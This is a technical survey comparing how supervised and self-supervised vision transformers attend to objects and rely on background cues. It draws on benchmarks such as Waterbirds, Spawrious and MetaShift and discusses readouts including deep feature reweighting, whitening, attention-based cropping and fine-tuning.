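Rammohan and colleagues average the CLS token's last-layer attention over the heads, which gives one weight per patch, with the weights summing to 1. The "mass" is the sum of the weights inside the object's bounding box. The "hit rate" is the share of photographs in which the patch with the largest weight lies inside the box. For example, if the patches inside a bird's bounding box receive 60% of the attention but a patch of sky outside it has the largest weight, the mass is 0.6 and the photograph counts as a miss.

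If a model spread its attention evenly, the mass inside the box would equal the box's share of the picture, or 0.15 for a bird whose box covers 30 of 196 patches. ImageNet's boxes are often much larger, and evenly spread attention would give a mass above 0.8 for a box that covers more than 160 patches. A mass of 0.5 therefore can't be judged on its own, but the masses of two models can be compared when they are measured on the same photographs and boxes.

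### DeiT and DINO

The closest comparison is between DeiT-S/16 and DINO's ViT-S/16:

| Model | Waterbirds mass | Waterbirds hit rate | ImageNet mass | ImageNet hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S/16, supervised | 0.394 | 0.157 | 0.442 | 0.301 |
| ViT-S/16, DINO | 0.689 | 0.939 | 0.681 | 0.849 |

DeiT and DINO differ even more in hit rate than in attention mass. On average, 39% of DeiT's attention falls inside the bird's box, but its strongest patch lands there only 16% of the time, so its peaks are usually in the background. DINO's strongest patch is on the bird more often than its attention mass would suggest.

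The two models share an architecture, training images, the AdamW optimiser and a batch size of 1,024, but they train for different lengths. DeiT trains for 300 epochs and processes about 300 altered copies of each photograph, while DINO's ViT-S trains for 800 epochs and processes 1,600 global crops of each, plus several times as many local crops. The augmentations also differ. DeiT's augmentations blend pairs of photographs, paste rectangles from one photograph into another and erase random rectangles. A pasted rectangle can hide the object or add a second one, which may make attending to a single place less useful.

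Caron and colleagues provide a partial check on these differences. They kept the patches that held most of the CLS token's attention (60% of it according to the main text, 80% according to the appendix) and compared the resulting mask with the outline of the objects in PASCAL VOC, another set of annotated photographs. The score is the area that mask and object share, as a percentage of the area that they cover together. All the models are ViT-S/16:

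| Training | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 |
| Supervised | 27.3 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| DINO without local crops | 45.1 |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 |
| BYOL | 47.8 |
| SwAV | 46.8 |

MoCo-v2 is the contrastive predecessor of MoCo-v3, and SwAV trains a network to assign two views of an image to the same cluster. Leaving out the local crops reduces DINO's 18.6-point lead over the supervised model by 0.8 points, so local crops have almost no effect on where the attention falls.

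Training length is also an unlikely explanation. BYOL has the highest overlap, and Caron and colleagues report its results after only 300 epochs because longer training made it worse. The remaining augmentations are harder to rule out. Every self-supervised method in the table matches altered views of one image, so the table can't separate the effect of matching from the effect of the alterations. The table does show that high overlap is not unique to DINO's self-distillation.

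### Model size, patch size and registers

MAE, which matches no views, has much less attention on the object. The other models that Rammohan and colleagues tested also show large effects of size:

| Model | Waterbirds mass | Waterbirds hit rate | ImageNet mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-S/16 | 0.689 | 0.939 | 0.681 |
| DINO, ViT-S/8 | 0.757 | 0.978 | 0.720 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 0.649 | 0.934 | 0.659 |
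| iBOT, ViT-S/16 | 0.696 | 0.909 | 0.675 |
| iBOT, ViT-L/16 | 0.557 | 0.902 | 0.583 |
| MAE, ViT-B/16 | 0.474 | 0.879 | 0.551 |
| MAE, ViT-L/16 | 0.376 | 0.370 | 0.507 |
| DINOv3, ViT-S/16 | 0.767 | 0.913 | 0.723 |
| DINOv3, ViT-7B/16 | 0.577 | 0.798 | 0.649 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.480 | 0.166 | 0.525 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.561 | 0.815 | 0.567 |

On Waterbirds, DINO's attention mass exceeds MAE's by 0.175 at ViT-B/16 size, which is more than half of DINO's lead over DeiT at the smaller size. The larger MAE model also has a lower mass than DeiT-S, so pretraining without labels is not enough to put the CLS token's attention on the object.

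In all five self-supervised families in the study, the largest model has less attention on the object than the smallest. On Waterbirds, DINOv3's attention mass on the object falls 19 points from its smallest model (21 million parameters) to its largest (6.7 billion). On ImageNet, it rises to 0.740 at ViT-B/16 before falling. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, shows no such trend, and its smallest model has by far the lowest hit rate.

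Patches of 8 by 8 pixels raise DINO's mass at both sizes. On Caron and colleagues' overlap score, however, the small DINO model gets 44.7 with 8-pixel patches and 45.9 with 16-pixel patches. The benefit of smaller patches therefore depends on the measure, but DINO outperforms supervised training on both.

Part of the size effect involves register tokens. In many large vision transformers, some background patches develop unusually large vectors partway through the network and attract much of the CLS token's attention. Developers add registers, which are extra learned tokens not tied to any patch, to absorb this attention. In ViT-G, the largest DINOv2 model, registers receive 41% of the CLS token's attention at block 32 of 40 and 55% in the last block. Over the same blocks, the mass on Waterbirds falls by 13 points. Since the mass counts only attention to patches, ViT-G's final figure of 0.608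 covers only 40% of the CLS token's attention.

Adding registers reduces the size effect but doesn't remove it. The mass on Waterbirds differs by 21 points between the smallest and largest DINOv2 models with registers, and by 37 points without them. In the large models without registers, the strongest patch lies outside the box in more than 80% of photographs. DeiT, which also has no registers, does about as badly on Waterbirds. A similar artefact could be responsible, although the smallest DINOv2 model doesn't show it.

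### Different layers and heads

In 2023, Walmer and colleagues compared the attention of six ViT-B/16 models at every layer, averaged over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the second half of the network, the average attention maps for DINO and MoCo-v3 showed blobs in the middle of the picture. Walmer and colleagues explain that these heads follow the object, which photographers tend to centre. The supervised model and CLIP instead attended to a few scattered positions that recurred across heads and layers and had no apparent connection with the scene. MAE and BEiT had the most varied maps, probably because they have to reconstruct every region.

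The scattered positions would help explain DeiT's hit rate, since a pattern that doesn't depend on the bird's position will seldom peak on the bird. They would also fit the results for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, which has slightly higher mass than MAE on Waterbirds but a hit rate of 0.166, compared with MAE's 0.879. The link to DeiT is less certain because the supervised model here was larger and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

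Most birds in Waterbirds are near the centre of the image, so a model could put a high attention mass on them by always attending to the centre. However, Rammohan and colleagues found that crops positioned using DINOv2's attention gave better classifiers than centre crops, so its attention does follow objects to some extent.

Walmer and colleagues also measured how well attention maps overlapped with the object, using the best head in each layer. Overlap plateaued by layers 3 to 6 in all six models, then dropped sharply in the supervised model and CLIP around the middle of the network, where the scattered patterns begin. Walmer and colleagues suggest that these two models process the scene before that point and use the later layers to reach a decision. If so, measuring only the last layer misses the stage at which a supervised model separates the object from its background.

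The choice of head matters for MAE. Its best heads overlapped with the object about as well as DINO's, but averaged over all heads, much less of its attention fell on the object. Some heads evidently attend to the object while others attend to the rest of the image. MAE's loss doesn't act on the CLS token, so before fine-tuning there is little reason for that token to attend mainly to the object.

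In large self-supervised models, localisation also peaks before the last layer. For MAE's ViT-H, Rammohan and colleagues found the highest attention mass on ImageNet in the 19th of 32 blocks. They also tried other ways of combining the heads in DINOv2's ViT-G, such as taking the maximum, but none gave better crops than the plain average. Averaging the heads therefore probably doesn't explain the early peak.

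### From attention to reliance

A simplified last layer shows why attention and reliance can differ. For one head, leaving out the normalisation and the small network that follow, the score for a class is

$$s = w \cdot x + \sum_i a_i \,(w \cdot v_i),$$

where $x$ is the CLS token before the layer, $a_i$ is the attention on patch $i$, $v_i$ is that patch's value vector and $w$ holds the classifier's weights. Attention is only one factor in each patch's contribution. Suppose the bird's patches hold 40% of the attention and each has $w \cdot v_i = 2$, while the background's patches hold 60% and each has $w \cdot v_i = 0.1$. The bird then adds 0.80 to the score and the background 0.06. The mass is 0.4, but 93% of what this layer adds comes from the bird's patches.

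By the last layer, every patch token has exchanged information with the others many times, so the value vector at the position of a lake may carry information about the duck, and attention on the duck may bring in information about the lake. The term $w \cdot x$ also contains everything the CLS token has gathered in earlier layers, which last-layer attention does not measure.

Kang and colleagues tested how much these complications matter in practice. They calculated the Token Spuriosity Index (TSI) for each photograph a second time, with attention weights in place of the influence of removed tokens, and correlated the two sets of scores:

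| Photographs | Score | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct | M-TSI | 0.308 | 0.613 | 0.288 |
| All three models correct | A-TSI | 0.228 | 0.806 | 0.329 |
| At least one model wrong | M-TSI | 0.235 | 0.591 | 0.395 |
| At least one model wrong | A-TSI | 0.168 | 0.825 | 0.584 |

On the photographs that all three models classified correctly, attention accounts for 38% to 65% of the variance in DINO's removal scores, but only 5% to 9% in the supervised model's. Kang and colleagues describe MAE's correlation as moderate. That description fits the photographs that at least one model misclassified, but on those that all three classified correctly, MAE's correlation is hardly stronger than the supervised model's.

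When Kang and colleagues used GradCAM heatmaps instead of attention, no model's correlation exceeded 0.34, and DINO's for A-TSI was close to zero, so DINO's removal scores are not simply easier to predict. Background patches with outsized attention do not fully explain the supervised model's weak correlation, because the researchers saw none in their experiments.

Attention maps worked better as a replacement for the bounding box. Kang and colleagues treated the patches with the most attention as the object and still measured influence by removing tokens. For A-TSI, the best correlations with the original scores were 0.68 for the supervised model, 0.79 for DINO and 0.84 for MAE, again on the correctly classified photographs. These figures somewhat overstate how well attention replaces the box, because both scores use the same removal results and the researchers reported the best case after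 trying between 5 and 80 patches.

Token removal also has errors, so a weak correlation between removal scores and attention scores could reflect errors in either. A correlation across photographs within one model also doesn't establish whether the average difference between two models is real. The methods partly agree on that difference, because DINO also has the lowest average TSI from token removal.

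Even so, low attention on the object is weak evidence that a supervised model relies on the background. Singla and colleagues tested the same two models in their noise experiment. They measured how much accuracy each model lost with noise on the object and with noise on the surroundings, and the ratio of the two losses was almost identical for both models. The models therefore differed greatly in attention but barely in this measure of reliance, though the RCS score does favour DINO. The two experiments used different photographs, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

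Even in DINO-like models, high attention on the object does not prove that the model ignores spurious signals. In CelebA's portraits, where the label is hair colour, Rammohan and colleagues found that attention fell on the face or lower body rather than the hair. A box around the person would count this as attention on the object. Within DINOv2, the largest model has less attention on the birds in Waterbirds than the smallest, yet a linear probe on its features handles misleading backgrounds better.

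## Datasets with planted correlations and the effect of the readout

The DINOv2 probes above were tested on Waterbirds, one of several datasets with a planted correlation. Experimenters know which images break the pattern, so they can use accuracy on those images to measure how much a classifier relies on the spurious signal. The same pretrained network can look fragile or robust on these datasets, depending on its readout.

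### Waterbirds, Spawrious and MetaShift

The birds in Waterbirds come from a collection of bird photographs called CUB, and the backgrounds from a collection of scenes called Places. The training set has 4,795 images in four groups:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The 240 counterexamples (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land) make up 5% of the set. A classifier that relied only on the background would get all of them wrong, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

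Class imbalance, as well as reliance on backgrounds, can lower worst-group accuracy. Landbirds make up 77% of the training images, so a classifier may learn to favour "landbird" for ambiguous images, which lowers accuracy on waterbirds against any background. Kirichenko and colleagues' test with plain grey backgrounds controls for this, but most studies report only worst-group accuracy.

*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann, 2025) describes the design of Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds. The training images show bulldogs in forests, corgis in deserts, dachshunds in mountains and labradors in snow. The test images show bulldogs in mountains, corgis in forests, dachshunds in snow and labradors in deserts. Every test background belonged to another breed during training, so a classifier that followed the background would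 score 0%, while guessing would score 25%. Because the dog and the background both predict the breed in the training images, the result depends heavily on which of the two a readout can use more easily.

MetaShift sorts ordinary photographs of each kind of object by what else is in the picture. Rammohan and colleagues used it to build MetaShift Animals, which has eight classes and gives each class different contexts in training and testing. For example, elephants appear with people, ropes and walls in training, and with water, umbrellas and cameras in testing. The classes are very uneven in size, with 1,188 training images of horses and only 57 of zebras. The researchers report accuracy on the worst class, which may be low because of few training images as well as the classifier's reliance on context.

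### Two readouts of the same features

Rammohan and colleagues froze DINOv2 models and compared two readouts. One was an ordinary linear probe. The other was deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method from Kirichenko and colleagues that fits the last layer to data in which every group is equally common. Both models in the table learned from 142 million images. ViT-S has 21 million parameters and ViT-G has 1.1 billion. The figures are worst-group accuracies, or worst-class accuracies for MetaShift Animals:

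| Model and readout | Spawrious O2O | Spawrious M2M | Waterbirds | MetaShift Cat vs. Dog | MetaShift Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, linear probe | 71.7% | 25.0% | 72.7% | 56.0% | 63.2% |
| ViT-S, DFR | 74.9% | 49.9% | 90.4% | 54.5% | 72.0% |
| ViT-G, linear probe | 77.7% | 52.4% | 92.8% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
| ViT-G, DFR | 89.9% | 73.9% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

O2O (one-to-one) and M2M (many-to-many) are two ways of pairing breeds with backgrounds.

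On Waterbirds, replacing the small model's linear probe with DFR raises worst-group accuracy by 17.7 points and eliminates almost two thirds of worst-group errors, without changing the network. Average accuracy rises much less, from 88.7% to 92.4%. Keeping the linear probe and switching to a model fifty times larger raises worst-group accuracy by 20.1 points, only slightly more than DFR does.

### How deep feature reweighting works

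DFR requires images labeled for both the bird and the background. The frozen network turns each image into a feature vector. The experimenter then draws the same number of images from every group and fits a logistic regression to this balanced sample. The regression becomes the new last layer. Because the sample is small, the experimenter usually repeats the draw and the fit several times and averages the weights.

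Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed version of the procedure in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They split a validation set in half and fit a linear probe to each of ten balanced samples from one half. They use worst-group accuracy on the other half to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, then repeat the ten fits with the whole validation set. Their Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images but only 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced sample drawn without repeats can have at most 52 images.

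In the earlier bird example, the log-odds weights were 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the bird. In a balanced sample, the background matches the label only half the time, so its weight falls to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the bird's weight stays at 2.20. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rises from 0% to 90%.

Real features seldom keep the two cues apart. Suppose one feature mixes them, $f_1 = c + 0.5b$, and another contains only the background, $f_2 = b$. A linear layer with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives the score

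$$s = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 = w_1 c + (0.5\,w_1 + w_2)\,b .$$

The background has no effect on the score when $w_2 = -0.5\,w_1$, because the negative weight on the background feature cancels the background's contribution through the mixed feature. The classifier thus uses the background feature to make its score independent of the background.

The 90.4% that ViT-S reaches with DFR therefore shows that its features encode enough about the bird for a linear layer to classify most birds on misleading backgrounds. The 72.7% from the ordinary probe is closer to what a user who didn't know about the correlation would get. Some of the difference may be unrelated to backgrounds, because making the groups equal in size also equalizes the numbers of landbirds and waterbirds.

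A poor DFR score doesn't prove that the information is missing. On MetaShift Cat vs. Dog, DFR scores slightly below the ordinary probe at both model sizes. Balancing can leave out useful images, and balancing the contexts seen in training does not train the classifier to handle new ones.

### Whitening the features

A linear probe can prefer the background even when the bird predicts the label just as well. Probes usually include a penalty on large weights, and Holstege and colleagues show that this penalty favours the directions along which the features vary most. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$, $v_k$ is the weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of one, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, then the penalty equals

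$$\tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

For the same typical effect on the score, a direction with a variance of 25 incurs one twenty-fifth of the L2 penalty that a direction with a variance of 1 does. If backgrounds account for most of the variation in the features, the probe can use them with little penalty.

Whitening rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It requires no group labels. In Holstege and colleagues' synthetic data, the spurious cue is five times as large as the core cue but matches the label only 90% of the time, while the core cue is almost free of noise. Their theorem covers large samples with even more noise features than examples. With these values, it implies that the core cue contributes about 0.97 to the whitened classifier's score and the spurious cue about 0.02.

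The result depends on the core cue being the more reliable one, because whitening removes the advantage of a cue that varies more but not of one that predicts the label better. In the theorem's limit, the whitened classifier weights the two cues as a least-squares fit would. For the bird example, those weights would be 0.67 for the background and 0.32 for the bird, so the background would still determine the prediction whenever the two disagreed.

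On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a probe on ResNet-50 features by 13.5 points. Holstege and colleagues report similar results for DINO's ViT-B/16, which has 86 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet-1K. On CelebA, rescaling each DINO feature separately worked about as well as full whitening. They had fine-tuned the DINO model on each dataset (for 120 epochs on Waterbirds) before fitting the probe, so the results don't show how whitening affects the features DINO learns in pretraining.

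A pretraining objective could still plausibly affect reliance through the variance of the features. Most of MAE's reconstruction loss comes from the background when the object is small. If MAE's features also vary mainly with the background, an ordinary probe could rely on the background even though the bird can be decoded from the features. Whitening the frozen features of DINO, MAE and a supervised model and comparing the gains would test this.

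### Cropping out the background

Rammohan and colleagues' crop-based classifier removes most of the background before computing features. A small DINOv2 model, ViT-S, first produces an attention map of the image. The method places a 64 by 64 pixel square over the area with the most attention, then a 32 by 32 square over the area with the most remaining attention. The two squares cover about 10% of a 224 by 224 image. A second model, ViT-G, turns each enlarged crop into a feature vector, and a logistic regression classifies the combined vectors. Training requires no group labels.

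This classifier reaches a worst-group accuracy of 95.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.8% for a probe on the full image. To find out whether attention mattered or any crop would do, the researchers placed a single 64-pixel crop in different ways:

| Input to ViT-G | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Full image | 92.8% |
| Crop at a random position | 47.4% |
| Crop at the centre | 86.3% |
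| Crop at the peak of ViT-G's attention | 89.9% |
| Crop centred on the annotated bird | 93.8% |
| Crop at the peak of ViT-S's attention | 94.4% |

Cropping helps only when the crop lands on the bird, and the benefit also depends on which layer's attention is used to place the crop. With the largest MAE model, placing the crops using attention from the 19th of 32 blocks instead of the last raised worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

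The benefit is larger when the model processing the crops is weaker. When ViT-S is also the second model, cropping raises worst-group accuracy from 72.7% to 80.4% on Waterbirds and from 25.0% to 58.1% on Spawrious M2M. The network's weights are the same with and without crops, so the gain on Spawrious is good evidence that the surroundings had been misleading the probe. On Waterbirds, DFR on the full image does better, at 90.4%. Adding crops to DFR can also help, raising ViT-S from 74.9% to 88.8% on Spawrious O2O. On MetaShift Animals, however, the crops lower ViT-G's worst-class accuracy from 75.9% to 70.8%, perhaps because they cut away useful parts of the animals.

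### Comparing objectives with a fixed readout

Cazenavette and colleagues fitted linear probes to several frozen ViT-B models. Their main subject was a way of compressing datasets into a few synthetic images, but they also report probes trained on the full datasets. The table gives average accuracies for three of the models:

| Model | Pretraining data | 120 dog breeds | Spawrious | 200 bird species | Waterbirds |
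|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 88.6% | 78.1% | 90.2% | 95.5% |
| CLIP | 400 million images with captions | 76.9% | 50.4% | 77.5% | 86.0% |
| MoCo-v3 | ImageNet-1K, 1.3 million images | 72.3% | 35.8% | 43.7% | 74.3% |

Average accuracy is informative on Spawrious because every test image has a misleading background. A probe on MoCo-v3's features can tell 120 breeds apart with 72.3% accuracy, but one trained on Spawrious gets only 35.8% with only four breeds. The features evidently encode much about breeds, but the Spawrious probe mostly fails to use it. The drop is smaller for CLIP and smaller still for DINOv2.

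MoCo-v3 probably does poorly on Waterbirds for a different reason. A probe on its features identifies the species of only 43.7% of birds, so those features may contain less information about birds. Its 74.3% on Waterbirds is also slightly below what a classifier would score by always predicting "landbird", if the test set has about the same share of landbirds as the training set.

The table shows that models pretrained without class labels can differ greatly from one another. It can't isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, because it includes no model pretrained on class labels and DINOv2 was pretrained on about a hundred times as many images as MoCo-v3.

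CLIP also allows a readout that involves no training on the biased dataset. In this method, called zero-shot classification, each image is assigned to the class whose descriptive phrase has features closest to the image's own. Rammohan and colleagues tested it with OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, which has 304 million parameters in its image encoder and was trained on about two billion captioned images. Its worst-group accuracy on Spawrious M2M was 82.1%, compared with 52.4% for a linear probe on DINOv2's ViT-G. On Waterbirds, DINOv2 did better, with 92.8% to OpenCLIP's 46.9%.

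A zero-shot classifier can't learn the pairing of breeds and backgrounds from Spawrious, but it can still use associations from pretraining. For example, photographs whose captions mention waterbirds presumably tend to show water. Cropping the images to the most attended region raised OpenCLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 64.5%, which fits this explanation.

### Changing how well the cue predicts the label

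In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over small photographs from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. They varied the strength of the planted correlation by changing how often the texture matched the class. They then fitted linear probes to frozen models and tested the probes on images where texture and object indicated different classes. The models included a ViT-B/16, DINOv2's ViT-B/14, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and convolutional networks. The paper doesn't state the pretraining data for each model.

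| How often the texture matches the class in training | Correct class, averaged over models | Class indicated by the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Accuracy falls by 12 points between 10% and 75%, then by more than 33 points between 75% and 100%. At 75%, a quarter of the training images contradict the texture, so using the object still helps the probe fit the training data. Most of that benefit disappears at 100%, where there are no counterexamples.

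The ViT-B/16's accuracy on conflicting images depended heavily on the readout. A probe trained with textures that matched half the time scored 89.4% on test images with the same correlation as its training set and 72.5% on conflicting images. Another probe on the same frozen network, trained on degraded images whose textures always matched, scored 89.1% on images like its training set but only 3.7% on conflicting images.

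Park and colleagues warn against ranking the models, partly because they differ in pretraining and number of features. In a related experiment with textured digits, when texture was uninformative in training, the best predictor of accuracy on conflicting images was how well a linear probe could read the digit's shape from the features. Weakening the correlation helps most when pretraining has made the core feature readable.

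*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, by Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), trained student models on images labelled by a teacher model, using ten teacher-student pairs drawn from DINOv2, MAE, CLIP's ViT-B/32 and two convolutional networks. When the teacher had learned from balanced Waterbirds data, including more counterexamples in the student's images increased the student's lead over the teacher in all ten pairs. When the teacher had learned from the usual unbalanced data, more counterexamples reduced the student's lead in worst-group accuracy in eight of the ten. Balanced images help less if their labels already reflect the background. The paper compares each student with its own teacher, so these results don't rank DINOv2, MAE and CLIP.

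### Early results for supervised transformers

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) was one of the first systematic studies of vision transformers on these datasets. After fine-tuning on Waterbirds, a supervised ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, while DeiT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-1k, reached 44.6%. ImageNet-21k has roughly ten times as many images, and Ghosal and colleagues concluded that more pretraining data makes transformers more robust. However, the two models also differ in augmentation.

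The journal version, by Ghosal and Li (2023), compares the two datasets within the same model families. DeiT-III is a later version of DeiT, and Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows:

| Supervised model | Parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet-1K | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Small | 22 million | 65.1% | 76.2% |
| DeiT-III-Base | 86 million | 69.6% | 82.5% |
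| Swin-Tiny | 28 million | 50.7% | 78.5% |
| Swin-Base | 87 million | 61.7% | 87.5% |

More data helps in every row, but it adds only 12.9 points for DeiT-III-Base, compared with the 44.7-point gap between ViT-B and DeiT-B in the earlier study. DeiT-III-Base also scores 25 points higher than DeiT-B, although both have 86 million parameters and learned from ImageNet-1K labels. Unless the researchers changed their fine-tuning between the two versions of the study, the recipe for supervised pretraining can therefore matter as much as a tenfold increase in data.

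### Full fine-tuning

Ghosal and Li also compared fine-tuning with linear probes on the same supervised models, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. These are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Model | Parameters | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | 6 million | 0.1% | 71.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | 22 million | 35.9% | 85.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 68.3% | 89.3% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved all three. Even on the training set, the probe on ViT-S classified only 39.3% of its worst group correctly, whereas the fine-tuned model classified every image correctly. Evidently, the linear layer could not fit the counterexamples with the available features, and fine-tuning changed the features so that it could fit them.

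The linear probe on DINOv2's ViT-S reached 72.7%, twice the score of the supervised ViT-S. The gap favours self-supervision at equal model size, but DINOv2 was pretrained on about ten times as many images, and the two research groups may have fitted their probes differently. After fine-tuning, the supervised model scores higher than the DINOv2 probe, so the choice of readout can reverse the ranking here as well.

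Fine-tuning can also destroy useful features. In the toy model of the horse's rein, the score is $s = w_a a + w_r r$, where $a$ is the animal's shape and $r$ the rein. If $p$ is the predicted probability of "horse" and $y$ is 1 for a horse and 0 otherwise, the gradients of the loss on the two features are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = (p - y)\,w_a, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r} = (p - y)\,w_r .$$

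If the last layer weights the rein feature twice as heavily as the animal feature, the error signal for the rein feature is also twice as strong. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever feature the last layer already uses most. Once the model classifies the typical images confidently, $p - y$ is close to zero for them, and most of the remaining gradient comes from counterexamples, such as a cow beside a rein, which push the network back towards using the animal feature.

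This could explain why more fine-tuning helped on Waterbirds. Ghosal and Li found that ViT-S's average test accuracy stopped improving after about 30 epochs, while its accuracy on the counterexamples kept rising until about 50. The same explanation suggests that fine-tuning should work less well with fewer counterexamples. When Ghosal and Li cut the training set to a tenth of its size, leaving only five waterbirds on land, the worst-group accuracy of DeiT-III-Base fell from 82.5% to 60.6%. The cut also removed typical images, so the shortage of counterexamples may not account for the whole drop.

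Park and colleagues observed the destructive effect directly, though in convolutional networks. They trained networks on images whose textures matched the class only at chance level, then fine-tuned them on images whose textures were highly predictive of the class. Accuracy on conflicting images fell from 30.5% to 4.7% after one epoch, and to zero by 48 epochs. Large-scale pretraining, which these networks lacked, might have slowed the change.

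There is little evidence on how the readout's effect varies with the pretraining objective. In the tests on Spurious ImageNet, final fine-tuning reduced BEiT's score more than a supervised model's, but BEiT had already been through one round of training on labels. For DINOv2, Rammohan and colleagues tested iFAM, a method that fine-tunes ViT-B on each dataset while learning to mask out irrelevant parts of the image. On Waterbirds, iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 94.0% for DFR on the frozen ViT-B. On MetaShift Animals, where the test contexts were new, iFAM's two versions reached 68.8% and 63.5%, compared with 73.5% for DFR.

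Rammohan and colleagues conclude that training attention on a particular dataset overfits its biases. They also cite iFAM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which fell from 100% for the most centred birds to 81.8% for the least centred, while the crop-based classifier's fell from 83.3% to 72.7%. Each comparison used only 1% of the test set, or about 58 images. On the off-centre images, 81.8% and 72.7% correspond to 9 and 8 correct out of 11, so one image could account for the difference between the methods. The MetaShift result is stronger evidence, but it compares iFAM with DFR, which uses group labels, and iFAM's masking could also have contributed to the lower scores.

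## What the training data contributes

Some ImageNet classes score badly under every kind of pretraining. Kang and colleagues averaged M-TSI, their ratio of the strongest patch influence outside an object's box to the strongest inside it, over the photographs in each class that all three of their models classified correctly. Space bar, puck and ping-pong ball take the top three places for the supervised model, for DINO and for MAE, and rapeseed is in all three top tens:

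| Class | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |
| Rapeseed | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.68 |
| All photographs | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

If the three models had ranked the 1,000 classes independently, the chance of even one class appearing in all three top tens would be about 1 in 1,000. The models also rank differently against each other on these classes than they do overall. MAE has the highest overall average but the lowest score for each of the top three classes, and DINO, which has the lowest overall average, has the highest score for ping-pong balls.

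### Why the same classes score badly

One likely reason for the overlap is that all three classifiers learned their labels from the same ImageNet photographs. Pucks usually appear with ice, sticks and players, so any readout trained on those photographs can lower its loss by using the players. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring photographs and report that in the sports classes the influential patches often lie on people rather than on the ball or puck. Basketball, volleyball and rugby ball each appear in two of the three top-ten lists.

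The space bar is a less clear case. Its box encloses a single key, so M-TSI counts the other keys as background, and Singla and Feizi's noise test had already shown that a convolutional network uses them. ImageNet also has separate classes for computer keyboards and typewriter keyboards, and their photographs look nearly the same, so the other keys don't help much in choosing among the three labels. But a long blank key is hard to recognise as a space bar without the keys around it, so some reliance on them seems reasonable.

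Small objects and incomplete bounding boxes could produce the same overlap without any shared reliance on spurious signals. When a ping-pong ball covers a single patch, the strongest patch would nearly always fall outside the box if its location were random. The tiny balls, and the rapeseed boxes that leave out most of the field, are the same for all three models, so they raise all three scores.

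The overlap disappears among the photographs that at least one model misclassified, where no class is in all three top tens. This is weak evidence against a common cause, because there are only about 12 such photographs per class, compared with 26 that all the models classified correctly. With so few photographs, a few extreme ratios can decide the ranking. Researchers would have to change the training data to measure how much it contributes.

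### Traces of cameras and compression

JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail, leaves faint patterns in an image's pixels that people rarely notice. So do cameras, which differ in their lenses, sensors and built-in processing. These patterns are convenient for experiments on spurious signals because an experimenter can change the compression without changing the object or the scene.

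*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 47 frozen models register these patterns. Of these, 11 were trained on class labels, 12 were self-supervised (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo-v3) and 24 were trained on images with captions (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP). The researchers saved each ImageNet photograph with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from each model's features. The classifier's accuracy exceeded 80% for some of the caption-trained models, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy was also high for many supervised models and was generally lowest for the self-supervised ones.

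To measure reliance on compression, they classified each test photograph by its ten nearest neighbours among stored photographs, under two arrangements of JPEG quality. If the test photograph shows a cow at quality 95, the favourable arrangement has the stored cows at quality 95 and all other stored photographs at 75. The unfavourable arrangement swaps the two qualities. A model that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both, so the gap in accuracy, called distraction, measures how much compression affects the answer. Caption-trained models had the largest gaps, followed by some supervised models, mainly the convolutional ConvNeXt. Self-supervised models had the smallest.

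Ramos and colleagues describe these set-ups as extreme, and no ordinary dataset would be arranged so precisely against a single test image. Compression matters mainly when it correlates with the label. When they assigned the JPEG settings at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with uniform settings.

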